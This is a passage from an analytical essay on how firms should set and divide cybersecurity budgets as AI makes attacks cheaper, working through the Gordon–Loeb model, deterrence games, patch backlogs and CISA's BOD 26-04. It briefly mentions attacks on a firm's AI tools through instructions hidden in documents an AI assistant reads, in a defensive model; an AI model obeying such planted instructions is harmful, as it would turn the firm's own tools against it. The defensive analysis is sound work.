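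With $20 million at stake, the collapse comes at a breach probability so high that it hardly matters. With less at stake, it comes at a much lower probability. In Gordon and Loeb's example of a $400,000 loss, with the same α, the best spending is zero if v is below about 10% or above about 70%. Suppose AI raises the breach probability of such a system from 50% to 80%. Its best budget then falls from $47,000 to zero under the exponent formula, but rises from $41,000 to $79,000 under the proportional formula.

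There is little evidence for choosing between the formulas. Willemson's *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* cites a study of Japanese firms and email viruses by Hideyuki Tanaka and Kanta Matsuura, which found that the exponent formula fitted better. But the study compared only these two formulas, and another might fit better. Willemson also objects that if v is exactly 1, the exponent formula leaves it at 1 however much the firm spends, which he thinks matches no real threat.

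The objection is strong against the formula as a general description, but some systems come close to fitting it. One example is an old server that the firm has to leave on the internet even though its supplier no longer patches it. More scanning achieves little, because there is no patch to install when the scan finds a flaw.

When the best budget for such a system is zero, the firm should stop paying to defend it as it stands and consider replacing the server, taking it off the internet or deleting the data on it. The risk isn't necessarily acceptable, because with v at 80% and L at $400,000, the firm still expects to lose $320,000 a year. Each of these options changes v or L directly, and the firm can compare its price with that expected loss.

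Another drawback of the exponent formula is that its total depends on how the yearly breach probability splits into the chance that an attack comes and the chance that it succeeds, which Gordon and Loeb call v. The split makes no difference with the proportional formula. With the exponent formula, a firm with a 30% chance of a breach should spend $355,000 if an attack is certain and has a 30% chance of success, but $670,000 if there is a 50% chance of an attack and a 60% chance that it succeeds. AI raises both the number of attempts and their success rate, and few firms could say by how much each, so the proportional formula is the safer choice for the total.

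### The 37% limit

The model's best-known result is that a firm should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37%, of its expected loss on additional security. Gordon and Loeb proved this for both of their formulas.

For the proportional formula with β = 1, the best spending as a share of the expected loss is (√x − 1)/x, where x = αvL. This share peaks at 25% when x = 4. For other values of β, the maximum share is (β/(β + 1))^(β + 1), which is about 30% when β = 2 and rises towards 1/e as β grows. For the exponent formula, the share is ln(x)/x, where x is now −αvL × ln v, and its maximum is 1/e, at x = e.

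Most firms should spend well below the limit. The example firm's best budget is 17% of its expected loss when v is 10%, and 11% when v is 30%. At the higher v, a 37% target would mean spending $2.2 million a year and would raise the firm's total cost by about $1 million compared with the best budget. That increase is four times what the firm would lose by ignoring the rise in risk. The limit also applies only to added spending, so it can't be used to judge a firm's whole security budget.

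*Investing in Cybersecurity* credits the mathematicians Marc Lelarge and Yuliy Baryshnikov with extending the limit beyond the two formulas to a large family of them. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) gives the condition as S being "log-convex" in spending, meaning that each dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it did.

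A short argument shows why that is enough. Let h be the share of the remaining risk that the next dollar removes at the best budget z. By the first-order condition that dollar saves exactly one dollar, so the expected loss that remains must be 1/h. Every earlier dollar removed at least the share h, so the expected loss that remains is also at most vL × exp(−hz). Combining the two gives

z ≤ vL × hz × exp(−hz)

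The quantity y × exp(−y) is never more than 1/e, whatever y is, so z is never more than vL/e.

### When a firm should spend more than 37%

The limit can fail when later dollars remove a larger share of the remaining risk than earlier ones. Gordon and Loeb had left open whether any formula that met their assumptions could break it. In 2006 Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, found one that did, based on threats that a firm can remove completely for a finite sum b:

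S(z, v) = v × (1 − z/b)^k, falling to zero when z reaches b

Suppose the example firm has a breach probability of 30%, could remove the whole risk for $6 million a year, and k is 2. Its best budget is $3 million, half of the expected loss, which leaves a 7.5% breach probability. Beyond that, each extra dollar saves less than a dollar. Willemson needs k to be slightly above 2 to satisfy the smoothness condition in the original model, and he adds a tail to the formula so that the risk never quite reaches zero. The best budget's share of the expected loss can then be arbitrarily close to 50%. He regards the smoothness condition as unnecessary. Without it, k can approach 1 and the share can approach 100%, because every dollar saves slightly more than a dollar until almost all the risk is gone.

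A firm faces something like this when a half-finished security project gives little protection. If it moves 90% of its staff to logins that need a hardware key, attackers can still target the other 10%, so the last stretch of the project may remove more of the remaining risk than the first did.

Kjell Hausken found exceptions to the limit before Willemson did, but he changed the assumptions to get them. In one of his cases, the first and last dollars achieve little and the middle ones achieve a lot. The best budget is then zero while the risk is low and jumps to a substantial sum once the risk passes a threshold.

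Fixed costs produce the same jump, and Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that their limit depends on having none. Suppose the example firm could lower its risk only by first paying $2 million a year for a round-the-clock monitoring team, after which further spending reduces risk according to the proportional formula. At a breach probability of 10%, the firm's spending plus its remaining expected loss would total $2.8 million, against an expected loss of $2 million if it did nothing, so it should spend nothing. At 30%, the total would be $3.4 million, against $6 million, so the firm should spend $2.7 million, or 45% of its expected loss. Investing becomes worthwhile at a breach probability of about 15%.

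This may be the most important exception for a firm facing AI-equipped attackers. A firm that correctly rejected a large project two years ago may now find that the same project pays for itself several times over. It would miss that project if it only raised last year's budget by some percentage. Before setting a total, a firm should rerun the calculation with the new v for every large project it turned down.

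For projects without large fixed costs or all-or-nothing benefits, 37% remains a useful check. A consultant who proposes adding more than that should be able to identify a fixed cost or explain why the last dollars would reduce risk more than the first.

### Attacks that come in bursts

In the Gordon–Loeb model, a firm sets its security spending once, for a single period. Real attacks often arrive in bursts, for instance after a flaw becomes public. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) lets the firm adjust its spending continuously over a year in which each attack makes another more likely for a while. It keeps the proportional formula, but defences lose value at a rate of 20% a year and sudden large purchases cost more than steady ones.

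Their simulated organisation faces about 60 attacks a year. Without added spending, 65% of them succeed, at an average cost of $10,000 each. The best policy raises spending after each attack and lets it fall in quiet periods, cutting the expected yearly loss from $395,000 to $142,000. Its net benefit is up to 15% higher than that of the best constant rate of spending if the organisation starts with little added security, and about 3% higher if it starts with a lot.

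Callegaro and colleagues then compared their policy with two that ignored bursts. One assumed a steady 61 attacks a year, the correct average, and came within 0.6% of the best result. The other used the quiet-period rate of 27 a year as the average. For an organisation with no added security at the start, the best policy did 8% to 11% better than this second policy.

In these simulations, using an out-of-date attack rate did far more damage than ignoring the bursts. A firm that still uses an estimate from before AI-built exploits makes the larger mistake. The numbers are only illustrative, since several inputs come from earlier work on synthetic data, and an organisation that suffers dozens of $10,000 breaches differs from one that fears a single $20 million breach. For the example firm, whose v is 28% once clustering is counted, the best budget falls only from $675,000 to $648,000.

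### A firm whose own AI raises its risk

So far v has been something that happens to the firm. But its own AI tools raise v too, so it has to choose its use of AI and its security spending together. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models that choice. The firm picks how widely to deploy AI, D, and how much to spend defending it, d. Its profit is

profit = (θ + μ)D − D²/2 − [D/(D + d)] × λDθ − d

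Here θ is how capable the AI is, and μ is how ready the organisation is to use it. The term D²/2 is the growing cost of reorganising work around AI. D/(D + d) is the chance that attackers get in through the AI systems, and λDθ is the damage if they do. The damage grows with θ because Choi assumes that firms give more capable AI wider access to their systems. Good internal controls, such as limits on what each tool can access, reduce λ.

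For a given deployment, the best defence is d = D × (√(λθ) − 1), or nothing if λθ is below 1. The square root comes from the same kind of diminishing return as in the Gordon–Loeb model. Putting it back into the profit formula gives the best deployment, D = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ). A worked case with λ = 4 and μ = 4, in the model's abstract units, shows what happens as AI improves:

| AI capability (θ) | Best deployment with no cyber risk | Best deployment | Best security spending | Chance of a break-in through AI | Profit |
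|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 25% | 0.5 |
| 9 | 13 | 2 | 10 | 17% | 2 |

When capability goes from 1 to 4, the firm should halve its use of AI but spend more on defending it. Choi calls this the deployment paradox. It arises because potential damage and the cost of defence together grow faster than the benefit. The firm would be right to refuse the upgrade, since its profit would drop from 2 to 0.5 and wouldn't return to 2 until capability reached 9. The paradox appears only if λ is above 1. If the firm tightened its controls until λ was 1, it should deploy 5 units of AI at capability 4, and its profit would be 12.5.

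Choi notes that the result depends on the assumption that access grows with capability, and shows that the paradox weakens or vanishes when a firm can give a stronger model no more access than a weaker one had. He cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than they needed and only 22% applied access controls consistently. He acknowledges that the survey is evidence of loose access in general, but not that the most capable systems get the most access.

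The example firm's own AI tools account for 0.4 of its 4.2 openings a year, and without them v would be 27.6%. Before any added spending, those openings cost the firm about $480,000 a year in expected loss. With the best budget, they add only about $63,000 to its total cost, provided that the spending protects them as effectively as the other openings. The tools are probably worth more than $63,000 to the firm.

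If the firm's AI tools can reach so much that a serious breach would cost $25 million instead of $20 million, its best budget rises to $766,000 and its total cost rises by about $183,000 a year, nearly three times the cost of the extra openings. The firm should therefore be more careful about what its AI tools can reach than about how many it runs.

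## Adjusting for attackers who respond to the defence

The $675,000 budget depends on Gordon and Loeb's assumption that attackers behave the same way whatever the firm does. In that calculation, the example firm faces 4.2 openings a year whether it spends nothing or a million dollars. This assumption fits reasonably well for criminals who scan the whole internet without checking who owns the machines they find. Other attackers choose a victim, probe its defences and decide how much effort to put into the attack. A firm's spending changes how often these attackers try as well as how often they succeed. The best budget may then be much larger than $675,000 or, in some cases, zero.

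### What it costs to make an attacker give up

Ebel and Mitra, in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, treat the problem as a game in two moves, which they adapted from a Cold War model of weapons deployment. The firm moves first and chooses its added spending, which lowers p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The attacker sees the result and chooses how many attempts, y, to make. Each attempt costs the attacker c, and a breach brings in G:

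attacker's expected profit = G × [1 − (1 − p)^y] − c × y

A further attempt matters only if all the earlier ones failed, so each is worth less than the one before, and the attacker stops when the next would earn less than c. If p is low enough, even the first attempt loses money. That happens when

p ≤ 1 − exp(−c/G)

which is roughly c/G when an attempt costs little compared with the prize. Ebel and Mitra call the spending that brings p down to this level the price of deterrence.

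For the example firm, p can start at 8.5%, the chance that an opening becomes an uncontained breach. Suppose each attempt costs the attacker $20,000 and the attacker expects a ransom of $2 million, slightly below the average payment reported in *Ransomware 3.0* (2025). If the firm spends nothing more on security, the attacker makes about 25 attempts and has an 89% chance of getting in. If $100,000 halves p, as in the proportional formula, the price of deterrence is $754,000.

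The Gordon–Loeb budget of $675,000 in added spending falls just short of that. With this budget, the firm's breach probability would be 9%, not the 3.9% that the Gordon–Loeb model gives, and its expected loss would be $1.9 million, which another $79,000 of spending would eliminate.

As a firm spends more on security, attackers try harder before they give up. In this example, attempts rise from 25 to 37 as the firm spends its first $217,000, because attackers need more tries to get in. Attempts then fall to 9 at $675,000 and to zero at $754,000. A board that judged the first $217,000 by the number of attacks would wrongly conclude that the spending had failed. Ebel and Mitra prove that the attacker's own spending never exceeds about 37% of the prize, a limit of $736,000 here.

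They also prove that the firm's best decision is always to spend enough to deter the attacker, spend some smaller amount, or spend nothing more. Small changes in the attacker's costs can change which of these is best.

| Cost of one attempt | Breach probability with no added spending | Price of deterrence | Best added spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 89% | $754,000 | $754,000 |
| $2,000 | 99% | $8.4 million | $8.4 million |
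| $800 | 99.5% | $21.2 million | $0 |

The middle row is close to what each Windows exploit cost Anthropic in its June test. In the last row, deterrence costs more than the $20 million it would protect, and spending less would also lose money because each dollar would save only about 94 cents. The best budget drops from $19.9 million to nothing at about $850 per attempt.

The same jump appears when p changes. In one of Ebel and Mitra's examples, a firm has $100,000 at stake, the attacker stands to gain $70,000, and each attempt costs $3,500. The best budget climbs to about $95,000 as the starting p rises to 65%, and then drops to zero. The Gordon–Loeb budget at 65% would be about $15,500. Ebel and Mitra find that the game gives a larger budget than the Gordon–Loeb model over broad ranges of p, and that this budget can approach the entire potential loss.

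The $8.4 million is only illustrative, because it depends on two simplifying assumptions. Ebel and Mitra assume that attempts are independent, so an attacker who fails 24 times has the same chance on the 25th. Real attempts often depend on the same few weaknesses, and a patch that stops one will stop the next. If attempts always succeeded or failed together, a second try would be pointless and the breach probability would never exceed p. Most firms are between those extremes. Ebel and Mitra also assume that the attacker knows p exactly, while a real attacker has to guess it.

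A firm can deter attackers more cheaply by reducing what they stand to gain. Because deterrence depends on the ratio of c to G, halving that gain roughly halves the cost of deterrence, from $8.4 million to $4.2 million in the middle row. Tested backups reduce the ransom a victim will pay, and deleting old customer records leaves a thief less to sell.

### Attackers whose AI wears down the defence

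Ebel and Mitra's attacker can only try more often. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, lets the attacker invest in AI, which changes the contest in two ways. His formula for the breach probability q is

q = q₀h / [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds)]

Here q₀ is the breach probability before either side uses AI, and h is the factor by which the attacker's AI strengthens attacks. The firm's investment in defensive AI is d, the breadth of activity it can monitor is s, and δ is how much each unit of defence achieves. The attacker's AI multiplies the original odds of a breach by h, and the firm's defence divides them by 1 + δds.

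Suppose q₀ is 10%, so the odds of a breach are 1 to 9. Attacks four times as strong raise the odds to 4 to 9, a breach probability of 31%, almost exactly matching the example firm's rise. If the firm builds defences with δds equal to 3, it divides the odds by 4 and brings the probability back to 10%.

Attackers can also use AI to weaken those defences, for example by evading a firm's detection software or flooding its analysts with alarms. If they halve δ, the firm divides the odds by only 2.5, and q rises from 10% to 15%. Bono calls this loss of effectiveness the adversarial discount. It affects only firms that have defences to weaken, so a firm that invests more in defence also gives attackers more reason to invest in AI. In his simulations, attackers at first respond to a stronger defence by investing more, but later cut back unless AI weakens the defence very quickly.

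As long as the firm finds it worth investing at all, its best breach probability is

q* = √( q₀ × h × price of a unit of defence / [(1 − q₀) × L × δ × s] )

The best breach probability therefore grows with the square root of h/δ, the ratio of attack strength to defence effectiveness, so it doubles when that ratio quadruples. The cases below use the example firm's $20 million loss, a q₀ of 10%, and an assumed price of $100,000 per unit of δds without attacker AI.

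| | Best added spending | Breach probability that remains |
|---|---|---|
| No attacker AI | $360,000 | 2.4% |
| Attacks four times as strong | $798,000 | 4.7% |
| Attacks twice as strong, defence half as effective | $698,000 | 4.7% |
| Defence a quarter as effective | $498,000 | 4.7% |

In each of the last three rows, h/δ is four times its original value, so the firm should accept the same risk in all of them, but its budget varies by $300,000. A security chief who asks for more money because "AI has made things worse" should therefore explain whether attacks have become stronger or defence less effective. Stronger attacks justify buying a lot more of the same protection, whereas less effective defence justifies a smaller increase. If defence became less than one-eighteenth as effective, with attacks no stronger, the firm should add nothing and stay at 10%.

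Bono's main result is that when a fixed team of analysts watches ten systems separately, the attacker's AI spending has ten times the advantage over the firm's that it would have with one system. If the analysts can link every warning on one system to activity on all the others, that advantage no longer depends on the number of systems. Even a link that passes on a tenth of the information cuts the factor from ten to about five. Bono has no data on h or δ, so his formulas can give the direction in which a budget should move but not the amount.

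### Finding flaws first or repairing quickly

A firm can discourage attackers by finding weaknesses before they do, or by removing intruders so quickly that a break-in earns them little. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) works out when a firm should pay for each. The model was written for attacks on AI systems, such as instructions hidden in a document that an AI assistant reads, so it applies most directly to the example firm's own AI tools. Applying it to ordinary networks is an extrapolation.

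As in Ebel and Mitra's game, the firm commits first. It buys a discovery rate, m, at which its testers find and fix weaknesses before anyone uses them, and a repair rate, μ, at which it ends a compromise. The attacker then chooses how hard to search. If the attacker finds the weakness first, the compromise lasts 1/μ on average, and both the attacker's gain and the firm's loss grow with its length. The attacker gives up when

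m × μ ≥ θ

where θ is the attacker's gain per unit of time, multiplied by the productivity of the search and divided by its cost. Doubling the repair rate therefore deters as well as doubling the discovery rate. Below the threshold, the chance of a compromise is 1 − √(mμ/θ).

Deterrence may still cost more than it saves. Majumdar and Chavan illustrate the choice with an example in abstract units, where both rates start at 1, θ is 4 and the firm loses 8 per unit of time. The prices in the table are for raising a rate by 1.

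| Price of faster discovery | Price of faster repair | What the firm should fund | Chance of compromise | Expected time compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | Neither | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 6 | Discovery only | 33% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2 | Repair only | 36% | 0.22 |
| 1.5 | 2 | Both, while attacks continue | 33% | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 2 | Both, enough to deter | 0% | 0 |

With these values, the firm should fund neither discovery nor repair if discovery costs at least 2 and repair at least 6. It should pay for full deterrence if discovery costs 1 or less, or if repair costs 0.25 or less. In between, it should fund whichever saves more than it costs and accept that attacks will continue. The rows for "discovery only" and "both, while attacks continue" have the same chance of compromise, so a firm that counted only break-ins would miss the benefit of faster repair.

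Majumdar and Chavan also vary the attacker's costs, which is what AI changes. When discovery costs 0.6 and repair costs 1.2, deterrence is the best choice if the attacker's cost per unit of effort is at least 0.6. At 0.25, the firm should fund both discovery and repair but is still compromised 58% of the time. At 0.125, all the new money should go to repair, which cuts the expected time compromised to 0.30. If the firm could buy only discovery, that time would be 0.79, and its total cost would be 6.57 instead of 4.10. In this model, limiting the damage is a better use of money than preventing the break-in when attacks are very cheap.

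That conclusion depends on losses building up steadily, as they do when ransomware stops a factory. It applies poorly to theft. The Binance attackers emptied five wallets in four minutes, too fast for any repair team to stop them.

### Slow patchers that were not worth attacking

Many firms have survived with poor security because attackers had more worthwhile targets. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call these firms "trailing-edge organizations" and describe them as having old software, few security staff and slow patching. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor logins.

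Low spending may have been sensible for these firms. Murphy and Stone argue that a shortage of skilled attackers limited the number of attacks, since there were always more vulnerable firms than people able to break into them. Skilled people could often earn well legally, and the risk of arrest deterred others. AI weakens all three restraints because it can run much of an attack unattended, guide a beginner through the rest, and remove the habits and reused code that investigators use to identify attackers.

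Ebel and Mitra's formula shows how suddenly a fall in attackers' costs can change the position of such a firm, even if the firm itself stays the same. Suppose a small company would pay a $100,000 ransom and its defences would let in one attempt in ten. If each attempt costs attackers $20,000, they stay away from any firm with a p below 18%, so the company is safe without spending anything. If each attempt costs $2,000, the threshold is 2%. Attackers then keep trying until they have an 81% chance of getting in, and deterring them would cost the company about $405,000.

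Attack costs may fall much further than that. *Ransomware 3.0* describes a prototype in which a language model carries out a ransomware attack for about $0.70 in usage fees per run, and predicts that criminals will turn to smaller victims they once ignored. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* (2026), Amazon's security team found that a Russian-speaking criminal with limited technical ability had compromised more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within six weeks, using commercial AI services to apply well-known techniques on a large scale.

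Murphy and Stone argue that a small firm shouldn't wait until attackers take notice, even if a breach may still cost it less than prevention. It can't catch up quickly, because many other firms will be hiring the same scarce staff after a wave of attacks, and old systems take years to fix. Their main example is Equifax, the US credit-reporting company. It had a security chief and regular audits, one of which had listed eight failings in its patching years before the breach. In March 2017 it missed one old server when it installed an urgent patch. Attackers got in through that server in May, stayed for 76 days and took records on about 148 million Americans.

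Equifax was a rich target, so its breach is better evidence of how slow repairs can be than of attackers turning to small firms. The move to small firms is still largely a forecast. Even if a gang can break into a thousand small companies, it must still negotiate with them, unless AI does that too.

### Choosing the model that fits a firm

The Gordon–Loeb model needs adjusting if attackers would change their effort on learning that the firm had improved its defences. Indiscriminate automated attackers would not, because trying one more address takes almost no effort. The firm can block these attackers but not deter them, so the model fits as it is. The WannaCry ransomware, for example, spread by itself to any unpatched machine it could reach, and a firm that had installed the patch was immune.

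An attacker who works on one victim at a time has to earn enough to justify the work. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that such attackers need victims whose value is both visible from outside and far above average. Cryptocurrency exchanges, payment processors and defence suppliers meet both conditions, but most firms with $20 million at stake don't. For the few that do, the models of Ebel and Mitra and of Bono fit better. A firm that exposes its own AI tools to documents or messages from strangers can use Majumdar and Chavan's model for those tools, whichever model it uses for its other systems.

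The firm can also check its own records for signs of targeting. An indiscriminate attacker who fails moves on, but one who has chosen the firm tries another way in, as the Binance attackers did when they turned to a second engineer. Two related attempts in a year are therefore better evidence of targeting than thousands of blocked scans.

AI is making the distinction between random and targeted attacks less sharp. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that language models let attackers tailor a ransom demand to the contents of each machine they break into, which used to take too much human time. A small firm could then be breached through a random scan and still face a ransom demand tailored to its own data. It can still use the Gordon–Loeb model to set its budget for keeping intruders out, but it should limit what one compromised machine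 can reach as carefully as a targeted firm would.

A firm that is unsure whether attackers will respond to its defences can calculate both the Gordon–Loeb budget and the budget needed for deterrence. If deterrence costs only a little more, as with $754,000 against $675,000, the firm should pay the difference. If it costs many times more, the firm should first reduce what an attacker could gain. The example firm isn't an obvious target and has seen no intruder return, so it keeps $675,000 as its central figure.

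## Dividing the budget between finding, fixing, detecting and recovering

The example firm should divide its additional $675,000 a year so that the last dollar on each budget line cuts expected loss by the same amount. If the last dollar on detecting intruders saves $3 and the last dollar on scanning for flaws saves 50 cents, the firm gains by moving money from scanning to detection until the two returns are equal. At the optimal total budget, the last dollar on every funded line saves one dollar. A firm with a smaller budget should still equalise the returns, but they will be above one dollar. A line whose first dollar saves less than the last dollar elsewhere should get nothing.

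This works simply when each line does its job alone, but finding and fixing depend on each other. A firm that finds a flaw and leaves it unfixed is as exposed as before, so in any month

flaws removed = the smaller of (flaws found and confirmed, fixing capacity)

Fixing capacity is the number of flaws a firm can check, patch and deploy fixes for in a month. The slower of finding and fixing limits how many flaws get fixed, so another dollar spent on the faster one saves nothing. The firm should therefore treat the two as a single budget line, put new money into the slower step until it catches up, and then expand both together.

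### Found, confirmed, reported, patched

Project Glasswing gives the best public measure of how far fixing has fallen behind finding. Anthropic scans open-source software with Mythos Preview and its other models, then reports flaws to the software's maintainers. The May figures below come from Anthropic's update and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message in which an Oracle engineer quoted the dashboard to a security mailing list. The November figures come from the current dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

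| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws that Anthropic or its partners reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a known patch | 6% | 12% |

By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the models' findings, only a sixth of the total, and confirmed 6,009 (94%) as real. Anthropic describes human review as the rate-limiting step. It has also sent maintainers 3,225 findings without that review, some at the maintainers' request, and these may include false alarms.

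Between May and November, the backlog of reported flaws without a known patch grew from about 1,500 to about 4,460, even though the share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled. Maintainers received about 3,500 more reports and patched about 530 more flaws. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog even with no new reports.

The May update of Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time was still left. Some maintainers patch without an announcement, so Anthropic misses those fixes. Maintainers were also already overloaded.

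The first reason mostly no longer applies, because the 90 days ran out in August for everything reported by May. Even if all 629 known patches fixed flaws reported by May, maintainers would have patched only about 39% of those flaws. The second reason still applies, and the count of reports has also included many duplicates, which is why the total fell between October and November, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

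The third reason has the most direct evidence. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly so that they had time to design patches. They were also receiving many poor AI-generated reports from other people. Serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to patch on average. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes the result as excess demand that prices can't clear, and gives as examples the closure of reward programmes for flaw reports at curl and HackerOne.

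The firms that have to install the patches are falling behind too. Organisations in Verizon's data fixed about 30% more flaws in 2025 than in 2024, according to Security Point Break (2026), but the number of flaws on their systems rose by 78%, from 296 million to 527 million. These totals count a flaw once for each machine it affects. Verizon's report compares the situation to a treadmill that keeps speeding up, according to Abbasi (2026) in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. Abbasi works for Qualys, which supplied Verizon's patching data and sells tools to address the problem.

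Tenable, also a vendor, cites research in *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* that organisations can fix only about 10% of their open flaws a month, whatever their size or maturity. If that is right, bigger security departments have not raised this rate, perhaps because bigger firms have correspondingly more flaws.

Adding capacity to fix flaws quickly is expensive. Bank of America added 1,000 contractors to the 3,000 staff working through flaws found by AI (Kobie, 2026, *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws*). The bank's chief executive put the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars in a quarter, but that sum also covers work on money-laundering rules, so nobody outside the bank can calculate the cost per fix.

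### Where another $100,000 does most

Suppose the example firm confirms 300 serious flaws a month in its own code and the software it buys, and can fix 60. The backlog then grows by 240 a month, or 2,880 a year, and each year's growth would take four years to fix at the present pace.

Suppose also that staff fix flaws in no particular order, so they fix a fifth of the dangerous ones and a fifth of the harmless ones. The dangerous ones left unfixed produce the firm's 1.9 openings a year through software, compared with about 2.4 if the firm fixed nothing. The table compares three ways to spend another $100,000 a year, using invented prices and the breach formula from earlier.

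| What the $100,000 buys | Openings through flaws | Saving in expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning that confirms 100 more flaws a month | 1.9 | $0 |
| Staff who can fix 20 more flaws a month | 1.7 | $190,000 |
| Ranking that puts 60% of the dangerous flaws among the 60 that staff fix | 0.95 | $1,180,000 |

Scanning saves nothing because the extra flaws it finds were already in the software and the staff still fix 60 a month. If checking the new reports takes as much time as five fixes, the staff will fix only 55, and expected loss will rise by about $47,000.

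Hiring enough people to fix all 300 flaws would cost the firm $1.2 million a year and save $2.5 million. Ranking the flaws would achieve nearly half of that saving for a twelfth of the cost.

Ranking works well because attackers use few flaws. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes a count by the security company VulnCheck of 100,000 flaws published in 2026, of which attackers are known to have used 1,363. At that rate, attackers would use about 4 of the example firm's 300 monthly flaws against anyone. The firm can fix 15 times that many, so its main problem is identifying them. The true number is somewhat higher, since attackers will start using some of this year's flaws later.

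The 60% catch rate for ranking is the least well-supported number in the comparison. But ranking is still better than hiring if it catches more than 27% of the dangerous flaws, which is only slightly more than the 20% that staff catch by picking at random. At 30%, ranking would save about $285,000.

Once the firm ranks its flaws well, further hiring barely breaks even. If the dangerous flaws the ranking missed are spread evenly through the other 240 flaws, another 20 fixes a month would cost $100,000 and save about $102,000.

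Scanning also has some value, because a newly found flaw can be more urgent to fix than the ones already known. This is most likely in code that only the firm uses, since nobody else is looking for flaws there. The firm doesn't need to buy the most expensive scanner. Axios reports that the security company Aisle, which uses a mix of cheaper models, found six of 18 flaws recently disclosed in curl, while Mythos Preview found one.

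### How to rank flaws

The oldest way to rank flaws is by severity, which measures how much damage an attacker could do with a flaw but is a poor guide to whether anyone will use it. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a free public service, instead estimates the probability that attackers will use a published flaw in the next 30 days. It can't score flaws in a firm's private code, and it estimates attacks anywhere in the world, so a firm must still check whether an attacker can reach the flaw on its own systems. Any score trained on human attackers may also be too low now, as Microsoft's ratings were in Anthropic's June test.

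In *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026), the security consultant Rocky Giglio raises a more serious problem with fixing only the worst flaws. AI helps attackers chain flaws together, so the remaining backlog of lesser flaws may add up to a way in. Giglio recommends ranking flaws by the path an attacker would take. A flaw on a web server may be able to wait if a firewall rule already blocks the attack, while a lesser flaw on a machine with a public address may need fixing first.

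Other firms have moved in this direction. Accenture's Jason Lewkowicz told Alspach that clients at first put about 80% of their effort into patching faster, and now put about 80% into rethinking their approach. These figures are his impression, and Accenture sells services for that rethinking.

The US government now has a ranking rule of its own. In June its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a directive called BOD 26-04, which tells federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and put off the rest. CISA (2026) gives AI as one reason, since it may further shorten the time between a patch and an attack. The deadline depends on four yes-or-no questions:

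- Can strangers reach the system over the internet?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of those that attackers are known to use?
- Can attackers reliably automate the whole attack, from finding targets to breaking in?
- Would they gain total control of the system, or only partial control?

CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* lists all 16 combinations, which fit into a smaller table. "Check" means the agency must also look for signs that someone has already broken in.

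| System on the internet? | Attack automatable? | Not listed, partial control | Not listed, total control | Listed, partial control | Listed, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 14 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | 60 days | 60 days | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| Yes | No | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| Yes | Yes | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days and check |

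The least urgent cases in the table matter as much for a budget as the most urgent ones. An agency may leave an unlisted flaw on an internal system until the next major upgrade if attackers can't automate its use, even if it would give them total control. That frees staff to work on flaws that must be fixed within three days.

A firm can also extend some patching deadlines by taking a system off the internet. If attackers could automate an exploit of an unlisted flaw and gain total control, this step moves the deadline from 3 days to 60. The deadline stays at 3 days if the flaw is listed, because an attacker may already be inside the system.

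If an AI model can automate an attack that used to need a person, the directive's deadline for fixing an unlisted flaw that gives total control of an internet-facing system drops from 14 days to 3. The directive doesn't give agencies more staff to meet the shorter deadline.

Checking whether anyone has used a flaw to break in also takes work. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, describes guidance that agencies should preserve evidence within a day of a flaw joining the list and report within three days whether anyone broke in. A firm that copies these deadlines should budget for investigators as well as patching.

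BOD 26-04 binds only federal agencies, though CISA encourages everyone to adopt something similar and agencies may write it into contracts. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for the US government, requires matching rules by 7 December 2026. Private firms lose little by borrowing the table, since it is free and they can adjust it. I would treat it only as a starting order for fixes, because four yes-or-no answers can't capture the risk from a chain of lesser flaws.

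### Patches that AI writes

AI could also relieve the shortage by writing the fixes. The best evidence is from Claude Security, which scans a company's code and proposes patches. In its first three weeks, customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws, according to Anthropic's May update. Open-source maintainers had by then patched 97 of the flaws that Anthropic reported. Anthropic says this is largely because a company can change its own code at once, while volunteers work through a formal reporting process.

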